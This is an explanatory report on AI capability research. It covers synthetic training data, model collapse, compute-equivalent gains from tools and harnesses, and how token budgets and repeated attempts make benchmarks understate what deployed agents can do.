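The best-known early success in post-training came in January 2025, when DeepSeek trained six smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, mostly worked solutions from its reasoning model R1. For the model with 32 billion weights, this worked much better than reinforcement learning alone. It solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 US maths competition, compared with 47.0% when DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to the same starting model.

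Synthetic post-training data now often consists of whole agent sessions. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) uses about 430,000 such sessions, most of them from the open-weight model GLM-5.2. The sessions cover programming, search, conversations with tools and office work.

In *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) used a model to turn 639 command-line tasks into 37,484 new ones over 15 rounds, at about five cents each. In each round, the model lengthened a task's solution, then rewrote the tests and instructions to match. Software kept a new task only if its solution passed the tests on a clean machine, and the next round could build on the tasks it kept. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, given four tries, solved 90% of the tasks from the first round and 2.5% of those from the last.

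The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B on successful attempts by Qwen3.5 models. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 41.2% to 47.9%, a gain of about six tasks. Reinforcement learning on the new tasks raised the original model's score to 49.4%.

In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), most of the same researchers ran 500 existing scientific programs on many inputs and showed an agent some of the inputs and outputs, but not the code. The agent had to write a program that also gave the right outputs for hidden inputs. For example, it might see the design of a gear with six teeth and have to write a program that could also draw one with 18.

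A large model made three attempts at each of 3,000 tasks and produced 1,422 successful trajectories. Training the smaller Qwen3.8-27B on them raised its average score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 47.9% to 53.6%. Training it on four other collections of agent data, with the same number of training tokens, gave scores between 47.2% and 49.4%, so the choice of examples mattered more than adding more agent data. But on 100 held-out tasks of the kind it had trained on, the model's success rate rose only from 1.3% to 3.3%.

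In maths, much of the recent evidence concerns models that practise on their own solutions. Yang's comparison of 20 such models, described earlier, found that they mostly improved by answering more reliably and finishing their answers more often, and that they produced few new solutions.

All these post-training results come from tasks that software can grade, so they are weak evidence of whether a model gives better advice or writes better essays. Gains on such work may be smaller, because developers can't easily discard bad examples without a reliable check. The judge described earlier, which trained on its own verdicts, ended up rejecting almost everything. The pretraining losses on everyday common sense also show that a model can improve on some tests while getting worse on others.

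### Model collapse

Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety when models are repeatedly trained on the output of earlier models. In the simplest example, someone measures the heights of 100 people and fits a bell curve to them. They then draw 100 new heights from that curve, fit another curve to those, and so on.

The variance measures how widely the heights spread around their average. Any 100 heights lie slightly closer to their own average than to the average of the curve they came from. If the person estimates the variance by adding up the squared distances from the sample's average and dividing by 100, the expected result is therefore only 99% of the previous variance. After t generations:

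expected variance = (99/100)ᵗ × original variance

The expected variance shrinks by 1% per generation, to about 37% of its original value after 100 generations. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) gives the general factor for a single fit to n samples as (n − 1)/n.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the average but doesn't prevent collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that the variance still shrinks to zero if the process continues forever. Something similar happens to a number that has an equal chance of rising or falling by half in each round. Its expected value never changes, but one rise and one fall leave 75% of it (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75). A few lucky runs keep the average up while almost all the others shrink towards zero.

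When each model learns from the previous model's output, rare things disappear first. If a word makes up one in 1,000 words of that output and the next model learns from a sample of 1,000 words, there is a 37% chance that the sample doesn't include it. A model that learned only from that sample would never produce the word, so no later model in the chain could recover it.

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on a language model with 125 million weights. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that, and repeated the process. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, averaged 34 for the model trained on the real articles. Training on generated text raised perplexity by 20 to 28 points. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church towers with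 a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, performance fell only slightly, although these models also trained for twice as long.

In that experiment, each new dataset replaced the previous one, but on the internet, old text mostly stays available as new text is added. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared the two cases by repeatedly training small models from scratch on simple children's stories. These are the losses for a model with 9 million weights, where lower is better. With "cautious" sampling, the model mostly chose the most likely next tokens.

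| Training data in each round | Sampling | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New stories replace old | Normal | 1.82 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| New stories replace old, but more each round | Normal | 1.82 | 2.18 | not run |
| New stories added to old | Normal | 1.82 | 1.74 | not run |
| New stories replace old | Cautious | 1.82 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| New stories added to old | Cautious | 1.82 | 1.75 | not run |

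Replacing the old stories with new ones did far more damage with cautious sampling, because it drops rare words and plots sooner. Adding new stories to the old ones prevented the damage with either kind of sampling. Having more data doesn't explain this, because the loss still rose when the researchers replaced the old stories with a growing number of new ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the original data even when models wrote it.

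Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Let c be the expected error after the first fit, which uses only real data. After n rounds with the same amount of new data in each:

error when new data replace old = c × n

error when new data accumulate = c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

After ten rounds, the first error is 10c and the second is 1.55c. The second never exceeds c × π²/6, or about 1.64c, because data from round i make up only 1/i of the pool when they arrive, so their noise adds c/i² to the squared error.

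In the regression example, accumulating data keeps the error bounded, but the error is still up to 64% higher than if the process had stopped after the first round. With real data in every round, it would have fallen to about c/n. Accumulation avoids collapse as Gerstgrasser and colleagues define it. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which counts any error significantly larger than the error from the same amount of natural data. The regression example would count as collapse under that definition.

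Turgeman and Tirer later studied what happens when new real data keep arriving. They returned to the bell curve but kept all earlier data and added a mixture of real and generated samples in each round, without labels to tell them apart. If the share of real samples stays above zero, however small, the estimates eventually converge on the true curve. Even with no new real samples, the expected variance never falls by more than a fraction 2/n of its original value, where n is the number of real samples at the start. With 100 real samples, that is a loss of at most 2%, compared with 63% after 100 generations of replacement.

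Convergence can be very slow, though. The average estimate improves about as fast as it would with real data alone if less than half of each batch is generated, but more slowly if more than half is. If nine tenths of each batch is generated and batches stay the same size, halving the squared error eventually takes about 32 times as many rounds, compared with twice as many for real data alone. A bell curve is much simpler than language, so we can't use these numbers to predict what will happen to language models, but they show why detecting generated text could still be worthwhile.

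So far, large-scale pretraining experiments have mostly tested a single round of training on synthetic data. Kang and colleagues discuss a theoretical argument by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues that even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. Kang's team found no such decline with rewritten pages, but the textbook chapters did show some of the predicted pattern. Results from a single round can't rule out damage that builds up over many generations.

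The 15 rounds of command-line tasks don't settle this either, because the model that wrote the tasks never trained on them. The experiment tested repeated reuse of tasks rather than repeated training of that model. Errors could still have built up from round to round without tests for each task, but about 78% of new tasks passed in both the first and the last round.

### What separates help from harm

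The safest conclusion from these experiments is to keep the original human data and add synthetic data to it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) likewise describes collapse as inevitable when many generations of models train only on synthetic data, and cites a proof that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable.

How much synthetic data to add is less clear. Kang and colleagues got the best results with about 30% polished pages. For textbook chapters, the best share was often below 5% when the models and datasets were small. Niklaus and colleagues found that 60% to 80% synthetic data worked best. Kim and colleagues used 75% for ordinary rewrites and 90% for megadocs, although their synthetic portion also included copies of the original documents.

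Several differences between the studies could explain this. Kang and colleagues measured how well models predict human-written text, which favours training on such text, while the benchmarks in the FinePhrase study consist largely of questions. Kim and colleagues had so little human text that the alternative to using synthetic data was to repeat the human text. The best share of synthetic data may also fall as models grow, since Kang and colleagues' projections suggest that larger models tolerate less of it. Developers therefore have to test the share for each combination of data and model.

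Variety can matter more than following instructions exactly. Niklaus and colleagues compared two models of the same size, Qwen3 and SmolLM2, at rewriting web pages as maths problems with solutions. In a sample of 1,000 outputs, Qwen3 always included both parts, while SmolLM2 gave a complete solution only 68% of the time. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's text scored 16.55 on average across the four formats, compared with 14.49 for those trained on Qwen3's. Qwen3's outputs were repetitive, and in a larger sample, 7,619 of 10,000 began with the word "Problem". SmolLM2 had also been trained on rewriting tasks, so variety may not be the whole explanation.

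In the command-line experiment, the researchers tried to keep the tasks varied by limiting how many could descend from one parent or belong to one category. The mix of subjects barely changed over 15 rounds, but individual tasks became more alike. The typical similarity between a task and the one most like it rose from 0.22 to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Examples also need a check that tests the right thing. In the first round of the scientific software experiment, 2,781 attempts produced a program that ran, but 1,591 of those programs gave the same output for different hidden inputs. Checking only that each program ran would have let them into the training data. The experiment's check compared outputs on the hidden inputs, and a human review found that it wrongly accepted 2 of 100 invalid results.

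If that 2% error rate applied to all 9,000 attempts, about 150 of the 1,422 accepted trajectories, roughly a tenth, would be wrong. Training on the collection still helped, so a check doesn't have to be perfect.

Successful attempts can also contain pointless steps. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the outcome has the same problem. The method in *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) therefore selects attempts that are short and contain useful steps, as well as being successful. Training on only 1,800 of these attempts raised programming agents' success rates by up to 10.8 points over training on attempts filtered by the final result alone, and the agents cost about 15% less to run.

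## Can gains from different additions be put on one scale?

If one addition raises a maths score by 10 points and another raises a programming score by 5, it is hard to tell which helped more, because points may be easier to gain on one test than on the other. Researchers have tried to solve this by converting gains into a common unit, usually the extra training compute that would have produced the same gain. This allows rough comparisons, but the results depend heavily on the test and the baseline. Multiplying the gains from separate additions also usually overstates their combined effect.

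### Converting points into compute

Tom Davidson and colleagues introduced the compute-equivalent gain in December 2023, in the Epoch AI review mentioned earlier. Suppose a model trained with an amount of compute C scores p on a test, and the same model with an addition, such as a search engine, scores p*. Let C′ be the compute it would take to train a model that scores p* without the addition. Then:

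compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that the addition raised the score as much as training with five times the compute would have. Nobody has to train the larger model if existing models show how the score rises with compute. If it rises by s points for every tenfold increase, an addition worth d points has a gain of:

compute-equivalent gain = 10^(d/s)

If a tenfold increase in compute adds 8 points (s = 8), an addition that raises the score by 12 points gives the same gain as using 10^1.5, or about 32, times the compute. With s = 4, the same 12 points correspond to 10^3, or 1,000, times the compute. A large multiple can therefore mean that the addition is very good, or that extra compute does little for that test.

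Real slopes also differ between benchmarks. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that accuracy rose about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and about 17 points on a set of competition maths problems. An addition that raised accuracy by 12 points would therefore match a tenfold increase in compute on the science questions, but about a fivefold increase on the maths problems. If the true slope on the science questions were 9 points, the same gain would match about a 22-fold increase. The slope also applies only to fairly large models, since most models trained with less than 10²⁴ calculations did little better than guessing.

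### The estimates from 2023

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments. They searched published results for cases in which a smaller model with an addition beat a larger model without it, and the ratio of the two models' training compute gave them a lower bound. For example, Toolformer beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, maths and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. The review sorts additions into five classes. The table gives an example of each:

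| Class | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer's five tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language test; about 2 on two others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Harnesses | LATS, which searches through many possible actions | Over 10 on short programs | None | About 80 times |
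| Choosing among solutions | A trained checker picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on school maths | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data generation | Training on the model's own programming puzzles and checked solutions | Over 22 on programming | 0.04% | Unchanged |

Epoch AI estimates that a typical addition improves results on relevant benchmarks as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30 would. The one-time cost of an addition, excluding labor, was below 10% of the cost of pretraining in every case and often below 0.1%. These figures are mainly of historical interest because they come from older models such as GPT-3 and PaLM.

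Some of these estimates were also doubtful at the time. In results from PaLM, asking a model to reason step by step had a gain of more than 9 on many tests. But PaLM's developers had trained its largest version on too little text for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with other models, they got gains between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, and the formula returned a meaningless 0.05.

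The slope can also distort the result greatly. Google had trained PaLM further on carefully cleaned scientific papers and chosen each final answer by a vote among the model's many answers. Using a straight-line slope, Davidson and colleagues calculated that the two changes together gave a gain of 1.2 million on one set of maths problems and 6 on an easier set. They considered some of these estimates implausibly high.

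A later estimate, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, replaces the straight line with an S-shaped curve fitted to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models. It uses the curve to estimate how much more pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering. On GPQA Diamond, the estimate was about 9 times as much. Across several models and three tests, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

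That figure covers reasoning training and longer answers together, but not tools. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two contributed about equally, so a tenfold gain would split into two factors of about 3. With longer reasoning, the model wrote 10 to 20 times as much text. The calculation assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, which Anthropic had not confirmed.

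### Do the gains multiply?

Two additions that repair many of the same mistakes are together worth less than the product of their separate gains, although the word "multiplier" suggests otherwise. Suppose each alone is worth 32 times the compute, or 12 points at 8 points per tenfold. If their points simply added up, the two would give 24 points, worth 32 × 32, or about 1,000 times the compute. If they overlap and give only 15 points, the joint gain is 10^(15/8), or about 75 times, so adding the second to the first multiplies the gain by only 2.4.

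As long as the slope stays constant, multiplying gains is the same as adding points. Researchers can therefore test whether gains multiply by scoring each addition alone and then together. Davidson and colleagues suspected that the combined gain would be smaller than the product of the separate gains, but they had too little data to check.

Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, have since run this test with GPT-5.2. The model had to translate 400 mathematical statements into the language of Lean, a program that checks proofs. It could have a search tool for looking up names and definitions, feedback from Lean's compiler, and a smaller model trained to make such translations. The table shows five of the eight possible combinations:

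| Tools available | Faithful translations | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.75% | |
| Search | 33.00% | +13.25 |
| Compiler feedback | 61.25% | +41.50 |
| Search and compiler feedback | 62.00% | +42.25 |
| All three | 60.50% | +40.75 |

Search alone added 13.25 points, but it added only 0.75 once the model had compiler feedback, because Lean's error messages also reveal wrong names and types. Together, search and compiler feedback added 42.25 points, less than the 54.75 expected from summing their separate gains. If each tenfold increase in compute added 10 points, search would be equivalent to multiplying compute by 21 without compiler feedback and by 1.2 with it. Search still cut the number of compiler runs by about 30%. The model without tools had only one attempt, so some of the gain from feedback may come from the chance to revise.

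Two additions can also raise performance by less than the sum of their separate gains because few solvable tasks remain after the first. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office work in simulated email, calendar and document services, adding instructions for using each service, a prompt with ten general rules, or both. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, either addition alone raised the success rate from below 10% to roughly 55–60%, and the other then added little. The stronger models may have run out of tasks they could do. For the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the two gains roughly added up, but the success rate reached only 39%. These success rates are based on only 20 tasks, so the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain.

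Some additions make a system worse. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components: tools, planning, memory, instructions to reason step by step, and prompts to review the work. On questions that require combining facts from several articles, a small Llama model averaged 23.3 out of 100 over ten runs with tools alone, and 17.7 with all five components. On school maths, the share of problems solved was 22% with tools alone, 24% with all five components, and 43% with all but planning and memory.

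These results come mostly from small, older models, and many from single runs. Prompts to review the work lowered the small model's score on the factual questions but raised the score of a Llama model almost nine times as large. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored no higher with all five components than with tools alone. Still, Liu could predict most of the variation in the small model's scores by adding up an average effect for each component. So effects measured in points can add up fairly well even when some are negative, though much of the variation came from whether the model had tools.

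The two helper models in FinNextAssist, described earlier, are an exception, because they gained more together than the sum of their separate gains. Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, also cite a harness for GPT-3.5 in which two methods worth 9 and 39 points separately appeared to add 49 points together, although they were unsure that they had interpreted the data correctly.

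They could only guess at a general rule. They sorted the classes of additions from largest gain to smallest, then multiplied the largest gain by the second raised to the power 0.6, the third raised to the power 0.36, and so on. They chose the 0.6 by judgement rather than measuring it. Under this rule, two gains of 32 would combine to 32 × 32^0.6, or 256, which is between the 75 and the 1,000 of the earlier example.

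The clearest measurement in units of compute comes from pretraining. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with various improvements to their design and training. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the improvements together would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 21.7, but the measured factor was 7.9. Tools may combine differently, but this result and the Lean experiment are good reasons not to multiply published gains.

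### When compute is a poor yardstick

One objection to a single scale is that each gain is specific to a task. Toolformer had a gain of more than 20 on some tests and none on translation, even though one of its tools was a translator. More training compute usually helps across many tasks, so a calculator with a gain of 20 improves a model much less overall than 20 times the compute would. Davidson and colleagues accept this and offer their estimates as a rough guide that is more reliable in aggregate than case by case. Averaging reduces random errors, but it can't correct for researchers' tendency to publish the tests on which their method does best.

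The unit also becomes unstable near a score of 100%. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute triples the odds of a correct answer. A 10-point gain then takes 2.3 times the compute from 50% to 60%, 13 times from 85% to 95%, and 190 times from 89% to 99%. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses curves that flatten at the top to relate pretraining compute to the scores models can reach after post-training. Such curves are more realistic than a straight line, but where they are nearly flat, a small error in the score still causes a large error in the estimated compute.

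For some tasks, no amount of training compute can match the gain from a tool. A model without tools cannot send an email, however long its developer trains it, so the gain from an email tool is infinite or undefined. Davidson and colleagues therefore did not estimate the gains from many harnesses and suggested comparing one agent with another instead. That works, but it measures only the improvement over a simpler agent, not the full value of the tools. Lifland and colleagues note that additions may also fail to make up for less training compute, since no addition is likely to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming.

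Finally, developers can build an addition's benefit into later models. Step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting method, and developers now train models to do it. An estimate of how much the prompt helped earlier models is a poor guide to how much it would help a model that already reasons without being asked.

Gains can also change with the size of the model. The pretraining study by Gundlach and colleagues found that the advantage of the transformer, the design behind current language models, over an older design was 7.9 times at one level of performance and 29 times at a higher one. With newer models, total training compute can also be a poor guide to which model is more capable. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

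### Price, human time and a common index

Comparing prices at equal accuracy takes account of running costs, which the compute-equivalent gain leaves out. For example, the checker in the table had a compute-equivalent gain of more than 26 but made each answer 200 times as expensive. Suppose a model in a new harness gets 70% of questions right at 2 pence per question, and the cheapest alternative with that accuracy costs 10 pence per question. The harness then cuts the price by a factor of 5, whichever tools it uses. The analysis of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard described earlier compared harnesses in this way.

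Prices also fall for reasons unrelated to the addition, such as cheaper chips and competition. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an estimate, meant to exclude both effects, that algorithms become about 3 times as efficient each year. This is close to another estimate it quotes, that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months. But MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* calculates a 16-fold annual reduction from the median slope in its data and about a 60-fold reduction from a weighted average. The estimates vary this much for progress as a whole, before anyone tries to divide it among separate additions.

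METR's time horizon measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, so it avoids the problem of tasks that a bare model can't attempt. If a new tool extends an agent's horizon from two hours to three, readers can understand the result without knowing about the model's training. But someone has to measure or estimate how long people take on each task, and small gains are hard to detect. METR's comparison of harnesses found no significant difference.

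The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. An addition that raised a model's score by 5 points would equal four months of progress at the later pace, or seven and a half months at the earlier one. Such an index suits additions that help with many tasks, because a tool that helps only with chemistry would barely change the score, even if it mattered a lot to chemists.

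Lifland and colleagues based their own forecasts on compute-equivalent gains, but recommended that future work rely mostly on raw performance. Raw scores show whether two additions overlap, though they don't make different tests comparable. Readers can also convert raw scores into other units later, but they can't tell from a published compute-equivalent gain of 32 whether the score rose by 12 points or by 6.

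## When does a test understate what the deployed system can do?

A test understates what a deployed system can do when users give the model something the testers withheld, such as a tool or more time. Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance, and the elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score in a test and its score with better elicitation. If a model solves 40% of the tasks in a test, and 65% when given tools and more time, the gap is 25 percentage points. Nobody knows the best possible setup, so researchers can show that a gap is at least a certain size, but not that they have closed it.

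### What testers leave out

A test most simply understates what the deployed system can do when it leaves out tools that system has. On the BenchCAD drawing test described earlier, Claude Fable 5.1 nearly doubled its score once it could run code and crop images. Testers can also get a low result by stopping the model after a fixed number of tokens, accepting only its first answer, or switching off its reasoning mode.

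A test can cost more when the model reasons less. In *OpenRUA* (2026), where agents control robots, GPT-6 Astra wrote more per turn at a higher reasoning effort (122 tokens instead of 90), but the average cost of an attempt fell from $11.80 to $10.00.

Many testers also use an older or cheaper model than the one people go on to use. This misleads anyone who reads the result as a fact about AI in general, although it isn't strictly an elicitation gap, because the model is different. In the same robot tests, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 24.0% of attempts and Claude Opus 5 in 72.5%. Sonnet 5 costs less per token, yet each success cost $93.30, compared with $18.90 for Opus 5, because Sonnet 5 failed more often and took about three times as many turns.

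### How much does a larger token budget add?

A token budget often counts what the model reads as well as what it writes. An agent that rereads an average of 50,000 tokens at each step therefore uses a million in 20 steps.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied the effect of these budgets in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models on five benchmarks and added existing results from two cybersecurity tests, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks. The models worked in a simple ReAct loop. The harness summarized older text when the context grew too long, and the model could submit up to 999 answers per task. In half the runs on the five main benchmarks, the harness reported whether each answer was right (or, on the medical test, its score). In the other half, it confirmed only that it had saved the answer.

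The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest budget in common use and the researchers' own limit:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 |
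| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 |

The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, so 11.7 points is between one and two problems.

AISI's blog post about the same research, *More compute, more capability*, gives figures that look quite different. It reports gains of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens, and about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam when it rose from 1 million to 5 million. AISI doesn't say whether these gains are relative or in percentage points, but the 22% is almost certainly relative, because the models' average score on Humanity's Last Exam rose only 11.9 points, to 41.7%, over the whole range from 64,000 to 5 million tokens. A relative gain of 22% would mean a rise from about 34% to 42% between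 1 million and 5 million tokens.

If the 25% is also relative, it would mean a rise of about 13 points on Terminal-Bench 2, where the final average was 65.7%. This is still ten times the gain in the table, because the table starts from the largest budgets in use. A tester who stops at a million tokens would miss most of the improvement that larger budgets bring, but little of it would remain beyond 7 million.

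Both sets of figures somewhat overstate the models' performance. The researchers counted a task as solved if any submitted answer was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Telling the models which answers were right also raised their scores. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 without it, and someone asking a real research question would rarely have such feedback.

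In cybersecurity, the gains continue at much larger budgets. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at that limit cost around $10. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points, so a gain that takes 1 million extra tokens at a budget of 1 million takes 25 million extra at a budget of 25 million.

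### Why a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks

Agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. AISI compared the time a skilled person needs with the fewest tokens any agent had used to succeed, across 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks. The results roughly follow a power law:

tokens needed = k × (human time)ᵃ, with a between about 0.7 and 1.0

Here k is a constant. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens. Counting only the successful run that used the fewest tokens for each task makes it less likely that the pattern comes from agents wasting tokens on long tasks.

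AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These rise faster than the formula allows, since going from a minute to an hour multiplies the tokens by about 1,000 but the time by only 60, so they are a loose guide at best. Individual tasks also vary a lot in how many tokens they need. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. It solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

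A fixed token limit tends to stop the longest tasks first, and the score doesn't show whether the model couldn't do the task or just ran out of tokens. For example, no model completed The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI estimates the attack would take an expert about 20 hours. An earlier paper that used the same simulation, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59% and required no special skill from the operator.

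A benchmark's average can rise smoothly with the token budget even if each task has a fairly sharp threshold. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues) found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a given task varies within a narrow range. If a task usually takes 5 million tokens, an agent limited to 1 million will almost always fail, and ten separate attempts of 1 million tokens each will probably fail too. Raising the limit brings a few more tasks within reach at a time.

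Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for large budgets. Agents may be doing work that would also cost more if a person did it, or they may be spending more relative to what a person would charge for the same work. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost of about $80 for The Last Ones, far less than an expert would charge for 20 hours of work.

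### Why newer models gain more, and what this does to trends

Extra tokens help only if the model can make progress with them. According to AISI, many earlier models lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from errors and planned poorly over long tasks, so running them longer mostly raised the cost. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that most models it tested stopped improving far below their token limits. Testers at that time could therefore set a moderate limit and still measure most of what a model could do.

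Newer models recover from more of their mistakes, so they can keep making progress for longer. McFadyen and colleagues divided the improvement between generations into three parts, using six of the benchmarks. Newer models could solve more tasks on all six, solved those tasks more consistently on five, and used fewer tokens per solved task on only four. Most of the improvement therefore came from solving more tasks and solving them more consistently, and a test with a tight limit can miss both.

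The token limit in a test affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. AISI estimates time horizons for cybersecurity tasks, as METR does for software, but at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon for the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. If the tasks are the ones AISI described in May, when the longest was 12 hours, the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation.

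The same models, on the same kind of task, appear to improve faster when the test allows more tokens. For models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives the doubling times as 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one. The exact doubling times are uncertain because the fit depends on a small number of models and very few long tasks.

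AISI set the lower limit because, without it, the best models solve too many of the tasks for AISI to calculate a time horizon. A constant limit also makes models from different years easier to compare. The resulting scores can rank models under equal conditions, but they are a poor estimate of what a well-funded user could achieve.

It is less clear that newer models get more out of each additional token. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that the largest useful token budget had grown over time, but that the gain per token showed no consistent trend. McFadyen and colleagues found that, once a model had started to solve tasks, the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens was clearly larger for newer models on the cybersecurity, mathematics and command-line benchmarks, but not on the other three.

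### One attempt or many

Most benchmarks accept one answer, but a user who dislikes an answer can ask again. McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total token budget among ten independent attempts to separate the effect of fresh attempts from that of extra tokens. The share of tasks with at least one success rose from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50.1% to 78.4% on HealthBench, where success meant scoring above a fixed threshold. On the other three benchmarks, it rose by 2.8 to 6.3 points.

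Those three involve long work with tools, so each attempt needs a large budget to make progress. On Terminal-Bench 2, ten attempts beat one only when the total budget reached 5 to 10 million tokens, compared with about 23,000 on HealthBench. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found a similar crossover in four agent systems. Extra tokens in one run at first improved the result faster than fresh attempts would have, but later did so more slowly.

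Cost also matters. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) compares methods by the following quantity, where p is the chance of success in one attempt and c is its cost:

−ln(1 − p) / c

If attempts are independent, the method with the higher value of −ln(1 − p)/c is the cheaper way to reach a given chance of at least one success, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and c is its cost. Suppose a short attempt costs 10 pence and succeeds 20% of the time, while a long agent run costs £1 and succeeds 60% of the time. The values are 2.2 and 0.9 per pound, so the short attempts are better. Ten short attempts cost the same as one long run, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

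This calculation assumes that attempts fail independently and that someone can recognize a success. An attacker can see whether a break-in worked, so the 89% is realistic for them. A patient who gets ten different answers to a medical question may not be able to tell which is best.

Retrying from scratch also helps newer models less. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. As models improve, tests may therefore understate their abilities more by setting a small token budget than by allowing only one attempt.

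### How old are the models in published studies?

Academic papers often test models well behind the best ones available. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used a language model to search 112,303 paper records, mostly from 2022 to early 2026. They found 18,574 papers that tested named language models on practical work in fields such as medicine, law, programming and education. For 12,668 of these, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the best model in the paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the test.

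The median gap was 10.45 points, or a little over eight months of progress at the recent pace of 15 points a year mentioned earlier. The gap widened by about 4 points with each later year of publication.

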